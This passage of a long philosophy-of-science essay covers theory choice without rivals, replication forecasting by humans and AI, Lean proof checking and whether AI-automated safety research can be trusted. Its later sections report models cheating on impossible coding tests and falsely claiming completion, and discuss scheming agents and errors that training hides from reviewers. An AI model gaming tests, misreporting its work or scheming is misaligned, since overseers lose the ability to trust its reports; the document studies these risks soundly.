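The no alternatives argument is much weaker for inflation. In some rival theories, the universe contracted slowly before it began to expand. Wolf explains that slow contraction also flattens space and evens out matter. Many of these theories become unstable when the contraction turns into expansion, and physicists have to modify gravity or add another field to repair them. But the theories avoid an infinitely dense beginning, and they predict almost no gravitational waves from the early universe. Inflation should produce such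 waves, in amounts that differ from model to model. By 2020 nobody had detected them, and data from the Planck satellite had counted against many of the simplest models of inflation. Most cosmologists still preferred inflation, but they could not support it by claiming that it had no serious rivals.

It is also hard to say what the theory of inflation is, since one survey counted 74 models of the simplest type alone. In 2017 Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb argued in *Scientific American* that physicists had adjusted inflation so often that nobody could test it any more. Guth and 32 other scientists replied that inflation is a class of models based on similar principles, and that several of its main predictions had succeeded. Van Dongen treats the exchange as a sign that physicists no longer agree on what counts as proper evidence. Whether inflation counts as one theory or many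 also matters for the no alternatives argument. A class of 74 models has fewer rivals than any one of its members, but it also predicts less, so a lack of rivals would support a weaker claim.

Dawid and Casey McCoy argue that inflation also has meta-inductive support, because physicists have successfully used fields like the one it needs and applied general relativity far beyond the distances at which they first tested it. Wolf disagrees, and his comparison with the Higgs mechanism is convincing. The standard model needed the Higgs mechanism to be consistent and fit the data, whereas the standard account of the expanding universe can do without inflation if one accepts some very special starting conditions. Inflation explains those conditions, which is a good reason to take it seriously, but the success of the older theories does not show that this explanation is correct.

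### Unconceived alternatives

Dawid's arguments all require scientists to judge how many theories they have not thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks history shows they are bad at this. Scientists could repeatedly think of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence, and later scientists thought of others that would have fitted it equally well. Stanford infers that our best current theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of yet. In *No alternative to proliferation*, a criticism of Dawid, the physicist Oriti (2017) argues that this history reverses the conclusion of the meta-inductive argument, because the record of past searches is a reason to distrust a new one.

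In the search example, someone who accepts Stanford's point will think that rivals usually exist and that searches usually miss them. If the chance of no rivals is only 0.1 and m is 0.95, a failed search leaves the theory's probability almost unchanged, at 0.28. Nobody had yet conceived the quantum theory of light when Lorentz and Einstein were arguing about light quanta, which gives this view some support.

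Part of Dawid's answer is that a theory's viability covers only a limited range of experiments. Newton's theory of gravity had a rival that nobody conceived of for more than two centuries, yet it still predicts the motions of most planets extremely well, so people were right to trust it within that range. This is a good defence of predictions that resemble those already tested. It helps much less with string theory, whose distinctive predictions concern energies far beyond any that experiments have reached.

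Stanford's examples share the selection problem of Laudan's list of failed theories. Historians notice when a new theory replaces an old one, but they seldom record the questions whose accepted answer never faced a serious rival. Chemists have not needed another formula for water since Cannizzaro settled on H2O. The chance of an unconceived rival probably differs greatly between a question like water's formula and a theory of everything, so neither Stanford's record nor Dawid's can give a single figure for all of science.

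### The case for multiplying theories

Oriti, who works on quantum gravity, thinks the no alternatives argument is harmful. He recommends that scientists construct as many alternatives as possible to the leading theory, even when it is doing well, and develop them far enough to compete with it. A rival may suggest a test of the leading theory that nobody would otherwise have thought of. It may also draw attention to a small discrepancy that supporters of the leading theory would have ignored, by making it look important.

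He also denies that a theory ever lacks rivals. When scientists say a theory has none, they have usually set conditions that exclude the others or dismissed them as too undeveloped. But a theory may be less developed because fewer people have worked on it, which is not evidence that it is false. In his view, scientists who say there are no alternatives are only reporting the result of earlier judgements, and it would be more useful to examine the reasons for those judgements.

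To show how weak the argument is, Oriti imagines that somebody has just proposed the first explanation of a new phenomenon. The explanation has no rivals yet, so the argument seems to favour it, and it would become less probable as soon as anybody proposed another. Dawid has a good reply. Nobody has searched for rivals yet, so none would be known whether or not any existed, and the lack of them leaves the theory's probability unchanged. In the search example, the probability would stay at 0.6. If somebody then found one of the four rivals, it would fall to 0.2, which is correct because the theory would then be known to have competitors that are just as likely to be right.

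Oriti makes a stronger point when he warns that the argument can create its own evidence. If physicists stop working on rivals because there are none, they will keep finding none. In the example, a good search raises the theory's probability to 0.73, and it stays there if nobody looks for another thirty years. Someone who counts the years but not the effort will think the case has become much stronger. String theory had become the dominant approach to its problem by the 1990s, so a fair estimate of its support has to consider how many people have since had the time and money to develop something else.

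Taken this way, Oriti's advice is a condition for using Dawid's argument well. A failed search for rivals is strong evidence only if people with different assumptions have seriously tried to find them. Oriti would not accept this compromise, because he thinks the right response to a lack of rivals is always to look for more. But a funder or official sometimes has to decide before the next search is over, and then the quality of the searches so far is relevant evidence.

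### Belief or pursuit?

In *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, Ruiz de Olano grants that Dawid's arguments may sometimes make a theory more probable, but argues that physicists also use them to show that a theory is worth developing. His example is J. J. Sakurai's 1960 theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. There was plenty of experimental data, but Sakurai could not derive quantitative predictions to compare with it. He defended the theory mainly by pointing to problems that it unexpectedly solved. Yet he admitted that serious theoretical faults kept it from being viable as it stood, so he was asking other physicists to develop the theory, not to believe it.

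Dawid thinks that the two purposes are hard to separate. Physicists may work on a theory because it is popular or easy to develop, but in his view a strong commitment requires a good reason to think the theory viable. One could defend this view in Sakurai's case by saying that the unexpected connections made it more likely that some repaired version of the theory would succeed. Ruiz de Olano answers that this changes the subject, because confirmation concerns a theory as it exists, not what it might become.

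Ruiz de Olano's distinction also matters for the meta-inductive argument. In his case for string theory, Dawid assumes that physicists successfully used arguments like his to identify viable theories while building the standard model. If physicists often used these arguments only to choose what to work on, some of the apparent successes do not show that the arguments are a reliable guide to what to believe. Judging their reliability would also require counting the theories that physicists pursued for the same reasons and then abandoned.

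Dawid is right that a theory's probability matters in deciding whether to pursue it, but, as with continental drift, the probability does not have to be high. By the same standard, string theory's unexpected connections are enough to justify continued work on it. Its less developed rivals also deserve continued work, and funding them would make any later failure to find a better theory more informative.

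## How well do scientists' judgements predict which claims last?

Nobody has counted how often scientists judged broad theories like atomism or continental drift correctly before a decisive test. Researchers have studied narrower questions, such as whether scientists give extra credit for novel predictions and whether older scientists resist new ideas. They have also asked people and AI systems to forecast whether published findings will hold up when someone repeats the study. These forecasts are the best evidence of how reliable such judgements are, because the repeated studies show which forecasts were right.

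### Do novel predictions get extra credit?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a new fact than for explaining a known one. The historian Stephen Brush asked in *Dynamics of Theory Change* (1995) whether scientists actually give more credit for predictions. General relativity is a convenient case because it explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, known since 1859, and also predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, which British astronomers first observed during the eclipse of 1919.

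Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, reviewed what physicists and astronomers had published about light bending and Mercury's orbit as evidence for relativity. Most physicists who commented in the first two or three years after the eclipse gave the two results equal weight. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to regard Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence, partly because it had been measured more accurately. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly gave light bending extra credit for having been predicted.

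Brush suggests that a novel prediction may even be weaker evidence at first than an explanation of a known fact. Theorists had spent decades trying to explain Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory, and had succeeded only by making implausible assumptions. Hardly anyone had tried to explain light bending, so a better explanation than Einstein's might still have turned up. Einstein's supporters couldn't plausibly say that no other theory gave the right amount of bending until about ten years later. This applies Dawid's point about failed searches to a single piece of evidence.

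Brush documents the physicists' reasoning well, but his conclusion that the main value of a novel prediction is publicity goes too far as general advice. When a prediction comes before the result, the theorist cannot have adjusted the theory to fit it. Einstein checked his equations against Mercury's orbit, but the theory had no constant he could tune to get the orbit right. Nicholson could tune his model atoms, so it mattered a great deal which spectral lines he had known beforehand. Predicting first can also bias the observers, because they then know what they are supposed to find. The astronomer Heber Curtis, who disliked relativity, had one photographic plate from a 1918 eclipse that agreed with Einstein. He averaged it with another that showed no effect and concluded that Einstein was wrong.

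The case studies in a broader project, *Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan, Laudan and Laudan, 1988), also did not support the claim that novel predictions are especially important. Historians in the project tested philosophers' general claims about scientific change against particular episodes, including Galileo's defence of Copernicus and Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether. Laudan and colleagues had broken the philosophers' accounts into separate claims, such as Kuhn's view that scientists first blame their own skill when a dominant theory runs into trouble. The case studies supported the claim that large-scale theories guide research in the physical sciences, but not the claim that scientists can safely ignore anomalies.

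The book has only seventeen chapters, and many of its episodes are famous, so it shares the selection problem of Laudan's list of failed theories. Critics also objected that the separate claims were so loosely connected to the philosophers' accounts that a claim could fail without counting against an account. Like Brush's work, the project describes how scientists judged theories. Finding out whether they were right to ignore novelty would require comparing how often theories with and without novel predictions later failed.

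### Do older scientists resist new theories?

Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this claim using the reception of Darwin's theory. According to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. The journal also mentions a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones.

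The results for relativity were different. Brush reports Frank Sulloway's analysis of 308 scientists whose opinions of the theory before 1930 are known. Older scientists were less likely to support it, with a correlation of −0.47 between age and support, so age accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation. Politically liberal scientists were more likely to support it, with a correlation of 0.38. The results for the three theories differ so much that the age of a theory's opponents is little help in judging whether their objections are sound.

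Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared the small fields these scientists had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the field than expected from the comparison, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more. The number of the non-collaborators' papers that reached the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

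Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals, though fewer outsiders entered when a star's surviving collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. Publications and citations do not show whether the newcomers' ideas were true. Still, the study supports Oriti's warning about failed searches for rivals, since a theory may lack rivals partly because its most eminent supporter is still alive.

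### Can several criteria be combined into one ranking?

Kuhn thought that scientists who share his five criteria could still reasonably disagree about their importance. In *Theoretical Virtues*, Schindler (2022) asked natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers how they rank the virtues of a theory, and the three groups gave very similar rankings. Social scientists were especially inclined to see simplicity as a reason to believe a theory, while philosophers were not. All three groups cared more about simple principles than about having few kinds of entities.

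Schindler infers from the survey that theory choice is much more determinate than some have suggested. But scientists who agree that accuracy matters more than simplicity may still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a much simpler theory. And the survey shows what scientists value, which may differ from what predicts success.

Even complete agreement on the criteria might not be enough. In *Theory choice and social choice* (Okasha, 2011), the philosopher Samir Okasha points out that choosing a theory by several criteria has the same form as an election, with the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. Suppose three criteria rank three theories like this:

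| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Two of the three criteria favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. Each theory therefore loses to another by majority vote, so there is no overall winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

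1. The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
2. If every criterion ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of A and B depends only on how the criteria rank those two theories.
4. No single criterion always overrides the others.

Awarding points by rank avoids the circle but breaks the third condition. Suppose theory A does better than theory B on three of Kuhn's five criteria and worse on the other two. With one point for each win, A beats B by 3 to 2. Now add a theory C, which comes last on the first three criteria and between B and A on the other two. If first place earns two points and second place one, B beats A by 7 to 6, although A and B compare as before on every criterion.

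Kuhn said there is no unique rule for choosing between theories. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable requirements for science, there is no acceptable rule at all, which Okasha considers a more worrying threat to the rationality of science. He takes his solution from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that the problem depends on using rankings alone. A ranking shows that one theory is more accurate than another, but not by how much, or whether the gain is worth a loss of simplicity. If the criteria supply amounts that can be compared with each other, an acceptable rule can combine them.

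Bayes' rule does this if the prior odds favour the simpler theory and the likelihood ratio favours the one that fits the evidence better. Statisticians do something similar when they choose between models. One common method gives each model the score

2 × number of adjustable constants − 2 × log-likelihood

where the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data, and the lowest score wins. A model with three constants and a log-likelihood of −50 scores 106. A model with six constants and a log-likelihood of −48 scores 108, so its better fit does not justify the three extra constants.

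Okasha later replied to two critics, Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga. Stegenga finds the appeal to richer information unconvincing for theory choice, and indeed nobody has a unit for fruitfulness. Morreau instead rejects Arrow's first condition. He argues that a theory's simplicity is fixed, while a voter's preferences can change, so a rule for choosing between Ptolemy and Copernicus need not handle every imaginable ranking. This is a good answer for a choice between known theories, but it helps less with a checklist for future claims, because the checklist's designer cannot know which rankings will come up.

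A compromise is to grade theories. Calling a theory "excellent" on accuracy and "poor" on scope gives more information than a ranking, without requiring exact measurements. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes one set of verdicts for all the criteria, and Boyer-Kassem (2026) also works with grades in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. But someone still has to decide whether an "excellent" on one criterion makes up for a "poor" on another. The best basis for that decision would be a record of which features went with past success, and researchers have tried to build one for published experiments.

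### Forecasting which findings will replicate

The largest such effort is SCORE, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find quicker ways of judging published research. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers studied claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Some teams forecast which claims would replicate, meaning that a study of the same question with new data would give a similar result. Other teams ran the replications.

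*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. Forty-nine per cent of the papers replicated by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. All the papers had appeared in well-known journals, so acceptance by a good journal was not enough to make a finding dependable.

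*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting whether claims from 3,000 papers would replicate. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded contracts whose value depended on whether a claim replicated, so the market price served as a forecast. In the repliCATS project, groups discussed each claim before giving estimates, which the researchers combined mathematically. When checked against 37 replications, the markets were right 73 per cent of the time and the groups 68 per cent. With so few replications, chance could shift either figure by about 15 percentage points.

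Other figures are similar. The Center for Open Science reports accuracy of 78 per cent for the markets and 76 per cent for the groups, but it uses the best-performing metric for each, which may slightly overstate their accuracy. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts correctly predicted the outcomes of about three-quarters of 132 replications. Earlier prediction markets, covering 103 findings, were right 73 per cent of the time.

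The forecasters' approval of a claim is useful but weak evidence. If they are 73 per cent accurate both on claims that replicate and on claims that don't, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 73/27, or about 2.7. Approval would then raise a claim's chance of replicating from 50 per cent to 73 per cent. A claim that started at 5 per cent, the prior that Fano and Macchia gave continental drift, would rise to only about 12 per cent.

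Forecasters do not seem to need much specialist knowledge. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged 27 well-known findings and were right 59 per cent of the time. When they also learned how strong the original evidence was, their accuracy rose to 67 per cent. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) compared groups of experts and novices on COVID-19 research, and also suggest that some of these judgements may not require expertise. People can apparently predict replication moderately well by noticing that a claim is implausible or its statistics are weak. Those clues would have been little help in judging the theory of light quanta, which seemed implausible but was partly right.

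### AI systems as forecasters

SCORE also tested whether AI could make the forecasts more cheaply. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems built to predict how human experts would rate a claim. The experts were fairly good judges, and the systems matched the general pattern of their ratings modestly well, but the systems could not tell claims that replicated from claims that did not.

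Markets run by AI had a similar weakness in a later experiment that combined human and artificial traders. According to a review on PREreview, when the artificial traders worked alone, their prices stayed between about 0.62 and 0.76, which amounted to predicting that all 30 test claims would replicate.

In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition to see whether newer methods, including large language models, could do better. As the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) explains, teams received each claim, details of the article and some key statistics, and had to give the probability that the claim would replicate. The organisers scored them with the Brier score, which is the average of

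(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The Center for Open Science has published results for all three rounds:

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated fifth of claims | Replication rate of bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
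| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51 per cent in the first to 63 per cent in the second, when teams had access to more replication results for training. Because 55 per cent of all the claims in the second round replicated, a place in the top fifth had a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, close to that of a human forecast.

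The advantage shrank in the third round. Only 46 per cent of the claims replicated, and the ratio for the top fifth was about 1.8. The claims came from a project on health behaviour instead of SCORE, and the Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have expected the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. The sample was also small. But the systems may also have partly learned the peculiarities of SCORE's papers, which would make them less accurate on a new kind of claim.

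The Center for Open Science says models need to score consistently below 0.20 before automated forecasts can be a workable way to evaluate research. A forecaster could reach 0.20 by giving every claim a probability of either 72 or 28 per cent and being right 72 per cent of the time. The target therefore roughly matches the accuracy people have already shown, and a system that met it would still misjudge more than a quarter of claims.

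Language models have done better at repeating an analysis than at forecasting new results. In another part of SCORE, at least five human analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, and 74 per cent of their analyses reached the original conclusion. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a similar task, and it reached the original conclusion in 96 per cent of cases. It also recovered the size of the original effect in 41 per cent of studies, compared with 34 per cent for the human analysts.

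A model can agree with most published conclusions and still be a poor judge of which ones will last. If about half of such findings fail with new data, we cannot identify the failures from reanalyses that nearly always agree with the paper. The model worked with the original data, so its reanalysis is not independent of the paper as evidence.

### What replication cannot show about a theory

Even deciding whether a finding has replicated takes judgement. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success to their results and got replication rates from 29 to 75 per cent. They also describe how hard it is to repeat a 2009 American study that used President Obama as an example. A new study could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the example matter, which is a theoretical question. If the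 new study fails, the original claim may be false or the researchers may have chosen the wrong leader, the same ambiguity Duhem saw in failed experiments in physics.

A finding can also replicate when its explanation is wrong. In 1886 Michelson and Morley repeated Fizeau's experiment on light in moving water and confirmed Fresnel's formula, though the ether theory behind it was wrong. Hullman (2026) gives an example from machine learning in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. A result that holds on several datasets may mean that a model has a real ability, or that test answers leaked into the training data for every dataset. She argues that people should not use checks such as replication as general measures of scientific quality unless they say what the checks are supposed to reveal.

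Replication projects also leave out most of what makes a broad theory hard to judge. Tyner's group began with 1,500 eligible papers and completed replications for 164, partly because they could repeat only what their money, skills and equipment allowed. Each replication tested a particular statistical claim. Geologists judging continental drift had to decide how several lines of evidence fitted together, and repeating du Toit's trip to South America could not have settled that.

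People who forecast replications well may not judge theories equally well. SCORE's forecasters were choosing between two outcomes that turned out to be about equally common, and similar studies had already shown roughly how often findings fail to replicate. Nobody knows how often new theories of matter or of the Earth fail. Even within a single field, a paper that does well on one measure of quality may do badly on another. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related.

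To replicate the agent's safety paper, researchers would train new small models with the same method and test their honesty again. If the new models behaved as the paper reported, the overseer could be more confident that the original result was not a fluke. The forecasting studies suggest that experts could often predict the outcome of such a replication, but the studies don't measure how well anyone can predict whether a larger model will stay honest outside the test.

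## Why are AI research claims harder to judge than human ones?

Some AI research claims are easier to judge than human ones. When an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the system. But most claims about how an AI will behave have no such proof, so people have to judge them by reading the research, where errors may be harder to find than in human work.

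### What a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of these problems as fully solved (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

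The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code, though about 45 per cent of the released papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog's guide to what such code proves.

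A Lean file contains a statement of a theorem and a proof of it. A program called the kernel checks whether each step of the proof follows by fixed rules. If every step does, the theorem is true as the file states it, but the kernel does not check whether the statement means what the author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If someone wrote this in Lean for all "natural numbers", the code would look right, but the statement would be false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse, because the proof would then succeed.

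A paper's Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with code, the code does not even state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

Some statements are much easier to check than others. The most striking theorem in the release is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. The company Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. That statement is much harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met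 anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a wrong entry in the catalogue would probably make the statement false, and a false statement has no proof.

The kernel can contain bugs, and in 2026 AI agents were very good at finding them. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, describes four additional checkers that now come with it in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent and the software that runs con-leche works properly. Another is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, since the same fault is unlikely to exist in both languages' software. This is another example of concordance, because the checkers' agreement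 is worth more if they are unlikely to fail together. Breitner (2026), the creator of con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

When the proof checker Lean has verified a proof, a reader who has checked the theorem's statement has to take very little else on trust. Someone overseeing an AI agent's safety paper cannot get the same assurance, because nobody knows how to write "this model will stay honest" as a statement in Lean.

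### How safety research could mislead without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents help study the safety of their own successors. Each generation works with human researchers to estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the next generation, which then helps assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

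They first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, experts reliably agree on whether the result is correct. Fuzzy tasks lack clear evaluation criteria, though some are still easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down a rule for deciding. The problem is with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a larger one. If reviewers tend to get this wrong in the same direction, agents that learn from their ratings will make the same mistake.

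Human safety researchers face the same tasks, so this does not yet show that AI research is harder to judge. The main difference is that developers train AI systems to win human approval. Errors that reviewers notice lower the system's score, so training tends to remove them, while errors that reviewers miss remain. Suppose an agent's papers contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. Training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors. It may leave the subtle ones alone or, if they make the papers more persuasive, increase them:

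| Stage | Errors | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| After training, subtle errors unchanged | 28 | 9 | 19 | 33% |
| After training, subtle errors doubled | 48 | 11 | 37 | 23% |

If the number of subtle errors stays the same, training has improved the research, because the papers contain fewer errors and fewer get past review. But the reviewers may now become overconfident. If they still believe they catch 74 per cent of errors, they will conclude from finding 9 that they missed about 3, when they missed 19. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI research might contain more errors after review than equivalent human research. That would require results closer to those in the last row, and they do not show that this is happening.

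Researchers have evidence that models sometimes fake success. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers could detect this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but someone reviewing a safety paper has no such knowledge.

Human scientists also want approval, and some write to please referees, but their colleagues have long experience of how people go wrong. AI systems may make unfamiliar mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested can see. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Models can also pick up subtler clues about who wrote a text, so a model might recognize a test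 from clues that no reviewer notices.

AI agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read. Even if each paper were as reliable as a human one, the total number of errors would rise and reviewers would have less time for each paper. Agents may eventually design their own measures of safety, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all the later research that used it. If the agents' arguments depend on concepts or patterns that people cannot understand, more reading time will not help.

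Combining the papers can also introduce errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But perhaps all ten rely on the same framework, the persona selection model, to understand how AI agents behave. If that framework is wrong, all ten can fail together, just as a mistake about a set of rocks could have undermined several of Wegener's arguments at once. The probability of scheming would then be much higher than the ten papers suggest, even if none of them contained an error.

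Human researchers share assumptions, as American geologists did about Pratt's isostasy, but copies of one AI model share much more, including their training data and the ratings that shaped them. Some of these assumptions will be easy to see, but others may become important without warning. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it could not would become unreliable at the same time. An overseer could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, leaving her fewer connections to examine, but she would then depend on the agent's choice.

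Bowkis and colleagues add that, as with the agent's paper, a company might discover such mistakes only after deploying a dangerous model. This is true of the decision that matters most, but developers can catch some mistakes earlier by comparing how today's models misbehave with what their tests predicted. They cannot observe, however, whether the same tests will work on a much more capable model.

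### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people mainly check whether a measurement improved, such as a model's score on a benchmark. In "normal science", which for him includes physics, biology, neuroscience and mathematics, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they cannot rely mainly on experiments or formal proofs and have to evaluate claims by thinking about them.

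Carlsmith thinks that much AI safety research resembles normal science, and that people have a good record of evaluating normal science. AI systems could therefore do much of this research, including experiments on how to detect scheming and how to help people judge difficult work. The results would make it safer to automate conceptual research later. He adds that companies will want to solve similar evaluation problems in other fields, because those problems would slow profitable automation.

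Carlsmith thinks the solutions from other fields might come too late, and he calls failure "unfortunately plausible". Even his limited optimism depends on being able to separate empirical work from conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this is possible. They describe the seemingly routine task of testing a model for bad behaviour, in which an agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic situation and how to interpret what the model does. These are conceptual judgements, and they affect what the experiment shows. Duhem had made a similar point about physics, where no experiment tests a hypothesis without further assumptions.

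The good record of normal science also supports Carlsmith's comparison less than it seems to. Physicists and geologists reached the right conclusions about light quanta and continental drift only after experiments settled the matter. To support the comparison, scientists would need to have judged theories well before such experiments, and their record on the ether and continental drift is much less reassuring.

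His division still works well if an overseer applies it to each claim in a paper instead of the paper as a whole. In the agent's safety paper, the claim that honesty scores went up is a matter of measurement. The claim that the training method caused the increase is ordinary science, and other researchers can test it on new small models. The claim that a larger model will therefore stay honest is mostly conceptual, and the decision to release the model depends on this claim.

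### A disputed paper in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is on Carlsmith's list of normal sciences, but a conceptual mistake can get past its reviewers too. In 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea came from GPT-5, as he explains in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*. He used AI models from three companies, having one generate each step and another check it, and the paper passed peer review.

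The paper concerns changes to quantum mechanics. In the ordinary theory, the equation that governs a system does not depend on the state the system is in, and physicists call the theory linear. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg proposed nonlinear versions, with an extra term such as

λ × ⟨O⟩ × O

where O is some measurable quantity, ⟨O⟩ is its average value in the system's present state, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, investigates whether such theories can be compatible with relativity.

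Relativity allows many equally good ways to slice spacetime into successive moments, and a theory's predictions must not depend on which one a physicist uses. GPT-5 proposed a test of this. If a physicist moves the slice slightly forward at each of two places too far apart for light to pass between them, the final state should be the same whichever place goes first. Hsu worked out what this requires of a nonlinear theory and concluded that nonlinear theories generally fail the test.

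Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the test detects a different property. A theory is local, in the sense that matters here, if the part of the equation for each place involves only quantities at that place. Oppenheim compared linear and nonlinear theories of both kinds:

| Theory | Linear? | Local? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
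| Standard quantum field theory | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Linear theory with nonlocal terms | Yes | No | Fails |
| Weinberg's term | No | Yes | Passes |
| Nonlinear theories with nonlocal terms | No | No | Fails |

The local theories pass and the nonlocal ones fail, whether or not they are linear. Hsu knew that Weinberg's term passes if measurements at distant places do not affect each other. But he argued that nonlinear theories would not preserve this independence, so the term would fail.

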